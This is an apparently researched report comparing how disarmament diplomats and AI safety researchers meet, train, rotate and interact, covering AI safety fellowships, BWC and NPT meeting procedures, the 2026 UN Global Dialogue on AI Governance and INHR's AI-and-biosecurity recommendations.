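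MATS has since widened its intake. It says the ten-week programme that began in Berkeley and London on 28 September 2026 is its first with a biosecurity track. It also invited applications from policy professionals, including people with backgrounds in biosecurity or nuclear policy. Applying took only an hour or two and, unlike the UN fellowship, did not require nomination by a government.

The best-known fellowships pay quite different amounts. The table gives figures for MATS, Astra (run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation) and Anthropic's programme. Astra's pay figures come from an online listing, *Astra Fellowship*, and its results from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from an unofficial copy of its programme page, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

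| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time |

Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, more than three times MATS's, although MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. All three programmes also pay for computing, and MATS provides $8,000 a month per fellow, more than the fellow's stipend.

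More than 80 per cent of MATS fellows have their short fellowship extended by six to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. Someone who takes the full extension spends over a year on stipends before finding a permanent job. A new diplomat, by contrast, normally has a salary and a secure career from the start.

The impressive placement rates don't show how much the fellowships themselves achieved, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 18 picks people who would often have found good jobs anyway. The programmes also report their own results and decide what counts as AI safety work. MATS cautions that its 2025 alumni survey, with 123 respondents, leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

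The rates also don't measure turnover at any one employer. Roughly a fifth of MATS's earlier graduates appear to work outside AI safety and security now, but the rest may have changed jobs several times. Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, maintained software for examining the inner workings of language models, and went through MATS. He now leads a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Despite his biology background, his team studies the transparency of AI models rather than biorisk.

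ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes another path, through policy. A former fellow pursued opportunities with the UN and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI and then joined Microsoft, working on AI governance throughout. Programmes choose which alumni to feature, so neither career is necessarily typical, but both fit the pattern of changing employers while keeping the same subject.

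Training programs may soon produce more juniors than employers can absorb. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. At about 120 people each, it would train some 360 annually, about a third of the 1,100 AI safety posts in the 2025 headcount. Senior staff to supervise them are already scarce, and the people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI systems to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

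Employers use fellowships partly as long job trials, but interviewees disagreed about how long they should last. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Either change would improve selection more than training.

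### Does rotation destroy memory?

The August question about the word "biannually" tested whether rotation had left delegates in 2026 struggling with the meaning of texts from 2011. The BWC's 2011 review conference had used the word when it encouraged members to provide information on how they carry out Article X, which covers peaceful cooperation in biology. The 2016 conference repeated the phrase.

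According to CBW Events, people who had attended the earlier conferences knew that it meant every other year. A 2018 paper from the ISU showed that members had followed that schedule. Delegates could also get the same answer from the other language versions, so they could have found it even if nobody from 2011 had been in the room.

This was an easy test, though, because the question was narrow and had a written answer, and Guthrie mentions no delegation that defended the other reading. Six months earlier he had seen delegations lose knowledge of a harder subject, how scientific advisory bodies work. Several people and organisations had put considerable effort into teaching diplomats about it before the 2022 review conference. By February 2026, after routine rotations, "perhaps only a handful" of national delegates had been through that preparation, and CBW Events reported that the lack of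 experience was "palpable" in some of their contributions.

That was one observer's impression, and he did not count people. But the two cases are compatible. A newcomer can learn from records what members agreed. Judging how to keep experts independent, or what a temporary working group can realistically do, takes experience that is hard to learn from files. Rotation therefore does more harm to the science mechanism, which members are still designing, than to the interpretation of old texts.

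As one remedy, Guthrie suggested in August that the chair could ask for help from diplomats who had led earlier discussions on particular topics and were still in Geneva. That would work only until their postings ended. Repeating the training before each important negotiation would be more reliable, but someone would have to pay for it every three or four years.

AI safety staff who change employers take their skills with them, and their published papers and open-source software remain available to everyone. But internal test results and the reasoning behind a company's safety thresholds usually stay with the company. If officials in 2040 disagreed about what a developer had meant by a capability threshold in 2026, they might have no equivalent of the ISU paper and would have to find the people who wrote the threshold.

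## Where does each group meet, and who is allowed in?

Disarmament diplomats meet in Geneva, The Hague, New York and Vienna on dates set by their governments, and every country that has joined a treaty has a right to a seat at its conferences. AI safety staff have no comparable right and can attend only what a host government, conference or research centre lets them into. Much of their everyday contact happens in shared offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The two groups' meetings began to overlap in July 2026, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, though few of the officials who spoke there seem to have come from the disarmament side.

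### The two calendars in 2026

The table lists the main meetings of 2026. ICML and NeurIPS are two of the largest academic conferences on machine learning. "Usual" marks a meeting that normally falls in that month.

| Month | Weapons treaties | AI |
|---|---|---|
| February | BWC Working Group, Geneva, 9–13 | AI summit, New Delhi, from 16 |
| March | OPCW Executive Council, The Hague (usual) | – |
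| April–May | NPT Review Conference, New York, 27 April–22 May | – |
| June | – | G7 summit, Évian, 15–17 |
| July | OPCW Executive Council, The Hague (usual) | Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7; AI for Good, Geneva, 7–10; ICML, Seoul, 6–11; World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 |
| August | BWC Working Group, Geneva, 17–21 | – |
| October | OPCW Executive Council, The Hague (usual) | – |
| November | CWC conference, The Hague (usual) | – |
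| December | BWC Working Group, Geneva, 7–11; BWC annual meeting, Geneva, 14–16 | NeurIPS (usual) |

BWC members scheduled 18 meeting days for 2026, going by the dates in UNODA's record of their December 2025 decisions. They had already fixed the total, so they took the five days for an extra February session from the session planned for August. Members must agree on the meeting schedule by consensus. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of meetings and left the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which agreed on one for 2018 to 2020.

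NPT members hold a two-week preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a review conference. The venue changes, and the last three meetings were in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025. CWC members all meet in The Hague for about a week each year, and the 41 on the Executive Council meet there several times in between. Most Council members have an embassy in the city, so they can also meet at short notice.

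Nobody coordinates the AI meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes five major AI gatherings that governments and UN bodies held in roughly six weeks, from the G7 in June to Shanghai in mid-July. Researchers plan their year with little regard for these gatherings. ICML in Seoul ran in the same week as the Global Dialogue in Geneva, so a machine-learning scientist with a paper at ICML could not easily attend both. NeurIPS tends to fall in the same weeks as the BWC's December meetings.

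### Getting into a treaty meeting

A government registers its BWC delegates through e-deleGATE, the UN's online system, and does not have to justify its choices. States that are not UN members, such as the Holy See, send a formal diplomatic note instead. For the August 2026 session, anyone without a long-term UN badge also had to register by 31 July to enter the building, according to UNODA. Diplomats posted to Geneva normally have the badge, but a visiting virologist normally does not, so a government that decides to bring one two weeks before the session may miss the deadline.

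Everyone else's access depends on their relation to the treaty. In December 2025 Egypt and Syria, which have signed the BWC but not ratified it, could take part in the meeting but not in its decisions. Israel, which has neither signed nor ratified it, applied to be an observer, as did the EU, the World Health Organization, the IAEA and three other international organisations. Thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended under a separate paragraph of the same rule, which think tanks can use. AI company staff have attended as speakers at a side event.

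Members failed to adopt those rules of procedure at that meeting, and observers' right to speak is still in dispute. Russia has long objected to observers addressing BWC meetings. It repeated the objection in February 2026, when delegates discussed giving large donors observer seats on a proposed steering group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The EU helps pay for experts from developing countries and funds the "Science for Diplomats" talks at BWC sessions. In August its ambassador was on the programme to help open a poster exhibition outside the Assembly Hall, but the dispute makes the EU's right to speak inside the hall less secure.

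NPT and CWC conferences also admit accredited non-governmental organisations to their open meetings and set aside time for them to speak. The OPCW's Executive Council meets without them.

### Who may speak, and in which room

At the February session the BWC chair allowed each delegation three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph and two for a second. If all 122 states that attended the August 2025 session had used their three minutes on one paragraph, they would have taken just over six hours, a full working day. The rule works because most delegations stay silent on most paragraphs.

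Delegates often can't agree to new wording on the spot. In February the French delegation told the room it was waiting for instructions from Paris on a set of linked paragraphs. The chair therefore sent difficult points to small groups and chose diplomats to run them, including Husham Ahmed of Pakistan, who ran several. A facilitator listens to the opposing delegations, drafts a compromise and brings it back to the full meeting. Ahmed said one of his compromises left everyone "equally unhappy", and members adopted it with minor changes two days later.

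This gives a middle-ranking diplomat from a mid-sized mission real influence over the text, if the chair trusts them and they can spare the hours. On two evenings that week, consultations began at 20:00 in a small room. One of the missions held a reception earlier on the first evening, so the organisers had to arrange for delegates to get back into the Palais des Nations after it closed. The August session had more space. It met in the Assembly Hall, the largest room in the building, and a timetable in the United Nations' *BWC Working Group 9th session* lists six smaller rooms for informal talks.

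Only the plenary, the formal meeting of all delegations, is public. The UN streams it, and the ISU posts each new draft on the session's web page. The small groups leave no public record except what their facilitators tell the plenary. On Thursday 20 August, delegates spent most of the day in those groups and returned to plenary at 12:20, in mid-afternoon and at 17:40. Someone watching the webcast would have learned what had changed but very little about who gave way or why.

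A good argument for closed rooms is that a delegate can try out a concession there without seeming to have made it. But closed meetings don't always work. On the opening day in August, delegations went back on informally agreed text, and the chair suspended the plenary for a small-group meeting. One delegate called it the most crowded they had known, and it achieved little. The small groups did better from Wednesday, when each dealt with one issue, and the plenary accepted the science group's wording on reports that day.

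Both kinds of meeting work by consensus, and some delegates complained in February that this gives individual states a veto. The NPT's rules allow members to vote if they can't agree, but in practice members have insisted on consensus for their final documents. To get around the problem, BWC delegates have discussed using a "silence procedure" for the science mechanism, under which a written proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Members don't have to meet, but a single objection can still stop the proposal.

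### What the UN's budget cuts change

The United Nations has cut its regular budget for 2026. BWC members pay for their own meetings through dues, so the cuts affect the BWC indirectly, through the UN staff, interpreters and rooms it uses. NPT members also pay for their meetings through dues, and the OPCW has its own budget.

No one has shown that the shortage of money reduced the BWC's meeting time in 2026. CBW Events attributes the shorter August session to the fixed number of days, and some earlier sessions moved to a temporary building because of refurbishment. The shortage is easier to see in the draft that delegates are negotiating. Members would agree "informally" on a replacement for a vacant seat on the science mechanism's Reporting Committee, to avoid paying for a formal meeting. Voluntary donations would pay for setting up new databases, and delegates have debated whether the experts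 should meet online, which is cheaper. These savings would make the treaty's work slightly more dependent on donors or on people with good internet connections.

### The AI summits

The summit series began in November 2023, when the British government invited 28 countries, the heads of leading AI companies and a number of researchers to Bletchley Park. South Korea co-hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies signed voluntary safety commitments. France widened the guest list for Paris in February 2025, and India widened it again for New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The name has changed each time, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, and severe risks have taken up less of the programme.

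Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that governments have announced hosts through 2028, but that the series still has informal rules, an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda set largely by each host. The host also decides who is invited. A state that Britain left off its list in 2023 had no procedure for getting onto it, whereas no BWC member can shut another out of a meeting. The G7 host also chooses its guests. In June 2026 France invited five partner countries and executives from six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with the leaders.

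Velasco and colleagues want two tracks of participation, a permanent secretariat, and extra technical meetings, so that bigger public events do not crowd out work on frontier AI. The problem is real, since thousands of people can't examine a company's test results together. But someone would have to decide who belongs on the smaller track. If the host decided, countries with AI companies and safety institutes would probably fill it, and most others would be left out, as they were in 2023.

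The safety institutes already have a small network of their own. Governments agreed in Seoul to link them, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African founder. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, mostly in private, and their agreements are not binding. A government needs some kind of testing body to contribute much, so most BWC members would have little to offer.

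### Conferences that anyone can enter

Machine-learning conferences are the most open AI meetings. Nearly anyone who pays the fee can attend, subject to capacity and visas, and reviewers judge papers without seeing the authors' names. Attendees don't negotiate agreements, so no one has a veto. The organisers publish the accepted papers for free, which provides a fuller record than any treaty meeting does.

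The openness of AI conferences such as NeurIPS helps only people who already work in the field. A foreign ministry official could buy a ticket but would find thousands of technical posters and no session meant for diplomats. A biosafety specialist would find the conference almost as hard to use. Because nearly all AI safety papers appear at these conferences, people who run biological laboratories can miss results that matter for laboratory security.

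### Berkeley and London

Between conferences, most of the work happens in a few neighbourhoods. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and many of the non-profits, including METR and Constellation, are across the bay in Berkeley. Constellation's building includes a shared office where staff from different organisations work alongside visiting researchers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs another shared office. Many of the field's conferences take place at Lighthaven, a venue owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the online forum LessWrong.

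London has a smaller AI safety hub than Berkeley. Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are based there. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office that has housed MATS fellows and several young research groups. Unlike in Berkeley, people can leave a start-up for the civil service without moving city, because the institute is in London.

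To get a desk in one of these offices, a person usually has to apply, work for a member organisation, or hold a fellowship. The field's philanthropic funders cover much of the cost through grants, and member organisations' fees cover some of the rest. The benefit is hard to measure, but a researcher who hears over lunch that a test doesn't work may save months, and a workshop organiser will think first of the people at the next table.

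The same circle also meets at workshops. FAR.AI has timed its invitation-only Alignment Workshops to fall close to the big conferences, in Vienna in 2024 and in Singapore and San Diego in 2025, much as think tanks time side events to catch diplomats in Geneva. The organisers choose the guests, often from a list of people who have expressed interest, and may pay for their travel. Many such meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it.

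AI policy meetings follow the same custom. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of dialogues involving the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, met under the rule on 23 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues later published an account of the arguments without naming who made them. In Geneva that month, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held an invitation-only round table for heads of AI policy initiatives from more than fifty countries, according to RegHorizon, a consultancy whose managing partner moderated it. India's mission also held a closed-door round table.

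Some meetings on biology are closed because participants may need to discuss how a model's safeguards failed and what the model then revealed. That justifies closing a few sensitive sessions, but not a general workshop on AI policy. Treaty bodies also hold closed meetings, but a BWC consultation that excludes the public is still open to any member state that can send a delegate, whereas a Berkeley workshop admits only people the organiser invites. People outside the United States and Britain are at a further disadvantage because they need an ordinary visa, while countries that host UN bodies have undertaken to let delegates in, though they do not always do so promptly.

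### How Geneva became an AI venue

Geneva's role as a venue for AI meetings began with the ITU, which is based there and has run AI for Good, a summit and trade show, since 2017. The July 2025 summit included a dialogue on AI governance. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries, including ministers.

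Meanwhile, diplomats in New York had been working on a more formal meeting. UN members promised a global dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its rules. The Dialogue takes place once a year for at most two days, alongside an existing meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The Assembly gave it no dedicated funding, asking the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and encouraging states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The Assembly attached the 2026 session to AI for Good in Geneva, partly because the ITU was already paying for that event.

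The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre by the airport, a few kilometres from the Palais des Nations. Attendance figures differ. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries. By either count, far more governments came than the 119 that took part in the BWC's annual meeting seven months earlier.

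Entry to the Dialogue resembled entry to a treaty meeting, but with more ways to get in. States sent a diplomatic note listing their delegates. Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations needed a signed nomination letter, and the organisers reviewed every request. The United Nations did not admit individuals without an organisation, which would have excluded an unaffiliated researcher such as the one who co-wrote the 2026 laboratory trial on AI and novices. For people with an affiliation, the Dialogue is much easier to enter than the BWC, and a company can speak as a participant in the main programme. Companies have even greater access at AI for Good, whose new Global Commission includes heads of state and executives such as Jack Clark of Anthropic.

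Speaking time was short. Each thematic session opened with a panel, followed by states and other participants who had signed up in advance. The session on safe and trustworthy AI ran for almost three hours. Its opening panel had 25 minutes for five speakers, and the moderator held them to three minutes per answer, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had warned before the event against two days of scripted national statements. The panels avoided some of that but left participants little time to respond to each other.

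The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the New York ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of it. Governments do not negotiate at the Dialogue, and the summary does not require them to do anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. Several participants in the Brookings discussion thought the Dialogue gave developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

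The consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, may have been more revealing. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. The disagreement resembles one in the BWC, where many developing countries want technology and training before they discuss controls.

### Did disarmament diplomats cover the Dialogue?

Most of the officials who spoke worked in digital or science offices or led general diplomatic missions. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's head of digital policy, delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). An adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) reports remarks by Ambassador Jia Guide, whose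 mission covers issues from trade to human rights.

Biological misuse would have fitted best in the session on safe AI. Its co-chairs were from the government of Costa Rica and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many corporate members. The opening panel had people from the Indian technology company Infosys, the Japanese government, the UAE, the EU's data protection supervisor and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They talked mostly about making different countries' rules compatible. The one prominent person with disarmament experience was Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and formerly India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament.

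The pattern among the organisers looked similar. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) thanks a secretariat led by UNESCO and the ITU, with support from the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's office. UNODA is not among these four bodies.

Disarmament diplomats may still have attended, since the speakers were a small fraction of the people in the room. Other Geneva mission staff took part in the week. Latvia's mission hosted a panel and India's mission hosted a round table. The EU had also spoken at an earlier preparatory consultation that the ITU and Switzerland held in Geneva. Large missions probably assigned the Dialogue to whoever follows the ITU. In a mission with two or three diplomats, the person who covers the BWC may well have covered the Dialogue too.

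The General Assembly encourages the split by handling civilian and military AI separately. It confined the Dialogue to the non-military domain. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the General Assembly resolution that mentions arms control and disarmament, leaves out civilian AI. A commercial chatbot that helps a criminal grow a pathogen is a civilian product, so it falls under the Dialogue, while the pathogen falls under the BWC. The separation is not complete. The scientific panel's report to the Dialogue included biosecurity among AI's risks, according to Tanner and colleagues, and in his opening speech Secretary-General António Guterres called again for controls on autonomous weapons. But a foreign ministry that reads the mandates literally has little reason to send its disarmament staff to Palexpo.

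### One week of each

The BWC Working Group's August session and the July AI week make a fair comparison because both lasted five days in the same city. The AI week combined the Dialogue, AI for Good and a UN forum on the information society.

| | BWC Working Group, 17–21 August 2026 | Geneva AI week, 6–10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 days, 6 scheduled hours a day | 5 days, of which the Dialogue took 2 |
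| Number present | About 480 national delegates, judging by August 2025 | Over 12,000 in all (RegHorizon); over 3,000 at the Dialogue (CADE) |
| Entry rule | Members by right; observers and NGOs under the rules of procedure | Dialogue: states by diplomatic note, organisations by nomination letter and review |
| Record kept | Webcast plenaries, successive drafts, short procedural report; none for small groups | Dialogue: webcast, automatic transcripts, co-chairs' summary |
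| Power to bind | None directly; recommends to the 2027 review conference | None |

The difference is larger than the last row suggests. The BWC delegates were drafting recommendations that a review conference could adopt for all 189 members, so they argued over single words. At Palexpo, a government could praise a common baseline for AI testing without taking on any duty, which helps explain the good attendance and mild tone. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the Dialogue can't constrain the United States or China and predicts it will do the most good by helping other countries align their technical standards.

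Most of the table would be blank for AI safety meetings in Berkeley, which have no set length or official attendance figure. Entry depends on an employer or an invitation, and the written record is whatever participants choose to publish. Yet the people there may have more immediate influence on a model's safeguards than anyone in Geneva, because some of them can change the model.

Both groups will have a major meeting in Geneva in 2027, the AI summit and the BWC review conference. BWC members are due to choose the conference dates in December 2026. Switzerland will invite the summit's participants, but any BWC member will be able to add an AI specialist to its review conference delegation by entering the name in e-deleGATE. The Global Dialogue moves to New York in May 2027, where the General Assembly is to review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Dialogue continues.

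## Where do the two groups meet each other, and who has moved between them?

The two groups meet mainly at side events in the Palais des Nations, and a few non-profit organisations arrange most of the contact. About 146 people from non-governmental organisations and research institutes registered for the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025. Between 15 and 25 of them worked on AI, and one worked for a company that builds frontier models. No government listed anyone from an AI safety institute. Moving between the fields seems to be rare. At least five people have done so, four of them out of disarmament, and none of those four went to an AI company or a safety institute.

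### AI organisations on the December 2025 list

The non-governmental part of UNODA's provisional list has 151 entries under 30 organisations. Five names appear twice because some people registered with two groups, which leaves about 146 people. The table covers the organisations with the clearest connection to AI.

| Registered under | People | Their work, judging by title or employer |
|---|---|---|
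| INHR | 15 | One from Anthropic, one from the Frontier Model Forum and two AI programme officers; the rest mostly in biology, security or philanthropy |
| Simon Institute | 6 | International governance of frontier AI |
| AiXist | 4 | AI, judging by the name; three of the four also registered with a Middle East disarmament group |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | 4 | Three in a programme on AI and emerging technologies, one on China |
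| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2 | Biosecurity policy |
| Safe AI Forum | 2 | AI policy research |

The lower figure of 15 includes only people whose title or organisation is plainly about AI. They are four of the INHR group, three people from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (which mediates in armed conflicts), and everyone from the Simon Institute and the Safe AI Forum. The higher figure adds everyone from AiXist and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an information scientist from RAND, two people from the biotechnology company Ailurus, and the founder of ALTER, a small group that works on both AI and biological risk.

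Most of these people work on policy. Michael Sellitto is Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. SecureBio, Active Site and METR, whose staff wrote the two evaluations described earlier, have no entries, and neither do OpenAI, Google DeepMind or GovAI. Delegates could have asked Sellitto how a company handles biological risk, but would have found few people to ask how a test works or whether to believe its result, with RAND's scientist perhaps an exception.

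Sellitto and Meserole both registered through INHR, a non-governmental group with offices in Geneva and the United States. The rules that UNODA (2025) sent to participants allow non-governmental organisations and academic institutions to attend the public sessions. A company is neither, so it needs a host organisation to attend. The 15 people registered through INHR came from at least ten other organisations, including RAND, Johns Hopkins University, Tianjin University and the student biology competition iGEM. The number of AI organisations with their own entry therefore understates how many were there.

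One member of INHR's group, Nicole Wheeler, worked for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious science. Britain's own delegation of 12 did not include her. Governments can add such people to their delegations. Uganda's had a "Science & Technology Facilitator" who also registered as a director of Nuo Bioscience, a non-governmental organisation. An AI specialist could join a delegation in the same way.

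The nine states that founded the network of AI safety institutes, along with the EU, all registered for the meeting. They were the best placed to send institute staff, but none of the 86 delegates they listed is identified as coming from an institute. None of the EU's nine observers came from its AI Office. The evidence is incomplete because the list is provisional and some entries give no employer. Someone may have been added late, but it would take several additions to change the overall pattern.

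The two sessions held since then could be checked in the same way. CBW Events' catalogue, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*, has participant lists for both, 23 pages for February 2026 and 37 for August.

### How the INHR dialogue reached Geneva

The INHR group grew out of a dialogue, mainly on the safety of military AI, that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) describes the participants as retired generals, diplomats, subject experts and people from the private sector. They come from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, India and several in Europe. Diplomats call unofficial talks Track 1.5 when serving officials take part with outsiders, and Track 2 when only outsiders do. INHR does not specify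 whether its diplomats were still in service, so the dialogue could be either.

In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. The group was asked to propose ways for governments to deal with the most serious risks without unduly limiting the technology. Members took part as individuals, so a company employee or a retired general could comment on a draft without committing anyone else. But readers can't tell who supported which proposal, and INHR warns that the text does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

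During 2025 the group met specialists at AI for Good in Geneva, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the BWC, where one community or the other already gathered. This was cheaper than organising a new conference, and it probably reached people who would not have travelled to one.

The result was 20 recommendations: three on training, eight on testing and industry practice, five on national policy and four on international cooperation. They cover both general-purpose models and specialised models trained on biological data, but only harms that could have a global impact. One is that governments should be able to red-team both kinds of model themselves. It includes advice to check dangerous designs with safe substitute experiments rather than by making them in a laboratory. Treaty specialists have another reason to support that advice, because a state that built a pathogen to test an AI model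 would have to convince other BWC members that its purpose was protective.

Another recommendation is for each government to name an official technical contact point on AI and biology to deal with other governments. A separate recommendation would connect the officials responsible for national security, disease control and AI security within each country. These two recommendations most directly address the gap in the December delegations. BWC members already have national contact points, but nobody at Britain's AI Security Institute or its American equivalent has an obvious counterpart in Geneva.

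INHR also wants BWC members to consider a mechanism for expert advice on AI and other new technologies. Delegates had already been negotiating one for three years.

Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations. They include INHR; universities in China, the United States and Russia; the military think tank United Service Institution of India; and the Chinese AI safety group Concordia AI. CNAS helped draft the text but has a policy of not endorsing documents. Two small companies signed, but no frontier AI developer did. It is unclear what Anthropic thought of the text. A developer might hesitate to sign because one recommendation raises the possibility of binding rules where competition stops companies from adopting safe practices voluntarily. But INHR described the endorsers as civil society, so it may never have asked the developers.

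Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs, paid for the dialogue. It belongs to the group of funders that supports much of AI safety. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, was one of the endorsers. INHR's group in December also included a biosecurity officer from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

INHR presented the recommendations on Friday 12 December, the last day of the Working Group's session. The event lasted 45 minutes, according to INHR's invitation, *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025). The speakers were Zhang Weiwen, a biosafety specialist from Tianjin University, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general. INHR's president, Eric Richardson, chaired. Nobody from an AI company was on the panel, although Sellitto and Meserole registered for the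 meeting that began the following Monday.

A document like this has no status under the treaty until a member state takes it up. The best reason for delegates to consider it is that people from China, Russia, India and the United States worked on it together while their governments disagreed about much else at the BWC.

### Safety institutes in Paris, treaty delegates in Geneva

Safety institute staff took part in a meeting on biological risk at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. NTI's biosecurity team and RAND held the meeting as an official side event, which was also for policymakers, AI developers and biosecurity specialists. Participants were to work towards a shared account of the point at which AI development creates unacceptable biological risk, plan research on technical safeguards, and look for ways the institutes could pool resources (NTI, 2025).

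They thought technical experts should first agree on red lines, and someone would then need to win political support for them. That second job sounds like work for diplomats. NTI's account does not mention any disarmament diplomats taking part, though its "policy makers" may have included some. Participants discussed continuing the work by enlarging the institutes' network and using the AIxBio Global Forum, a group of experts and policymakers that NTI started in 2024. NTI does not mention a role for the BWC.

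Six months later, during the Working Group's August 2025 session, NTI took the subject to the diplomats. It held a lunchtime event in the Palais des Nations on the Forum's statement about AI and biology. In its invitation, *A Call to Action* (2025), NTI promised AI and biosecurity experts and a discussion of what BWC members, industry and civil society could do. NTI made the case to both groups, but in two cities, and the institutes' staff and the treaty delegates mostly heard it separately.

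AI came up at three more side events in December, within five days. The United Nations' programme for *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists the first on Thursday the 11th, in the same room and at the same hour that INHR used the next morning. The third was the American event on the 15th about using AI to verify the treaty, with Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno as the main speaker. Its programme, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), starts with the question "What exactly is AI?" and then covers how AI could help against biological weapons. The organisers evidently expected some beginners, which was sensible because the room was full of people whose ministries had recently moved them from other subjects.

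The annual meeting closed on its first day, so that day's side events mattered more than usual. According to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years, and 90 minutes of consultations did not overcome them. People from AI organisations who had registered for three days of public sessions could attend only one day.

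### Scientists and advisers as go-betweens

UNIDIR and the ISU held the most specialised of these meetings in August 2026, running two dialogues alongside the Working Group's session. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the first was about designing the BWC's science mechanism. The speakers had experience of other advisory bodies, including the OPCW's board and the panel that advises the UN Secretary-General. Some recommended recording dissenting views openly in a final report, which may reassure delegates who worry about a consensus rule. Another lesson was that scientific advice has an effect only after someone has translated it for diplomats, through short briefs and informal talks.

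The second dialogue was on practical tools. RAND presented its risk scale for biological AI models. IBBIS, a Swiss-based organisation that helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, showed software for checking sequences and a map of the rules in more than fifty regulatory frameworks. Researchers in Hamburg are using AI to detect when a factory has replaced its declared bacterial strain with another, which might be making something harmful. VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification, and King's College London had borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards. They listed the steps from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, and the signs an inspector could observe at each step. The declarations that BWC members already exchange covered only some of those signs.

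UNIDIR names no AI company or safety institute among the participants. The AI shown was mostly specialised software for biologists, so chatbots, which worry the companies most, seem to have received little attention. The dialogues, held on 20 and 21 August, also competed with the negotiations for the attention of the smallest delegations.

A few national delegates had already discussed AI in another setting. In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a global network of science academies, held a trial run in Trieste of a scientific advisory body for the BWC. Participants considered how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, first together and then in two smaller groups. Three participants have the same names as members of state delegations in December 2025. Cédric Invernizzi heads biological arms control at Switzerland's civil protection office, Kayhan Azadmanesh works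 at the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and Jonathan Forman, who played the science adviser in Trieste, advises the US Department of Energy.

These three are probably the best answer to the point that no delegate has AI in their job title. They are scientists with government posts, from countries that seldom agree, who have thought about AI and the treaty together. They aren't AI specialists, though, and they are only three people out of 501.

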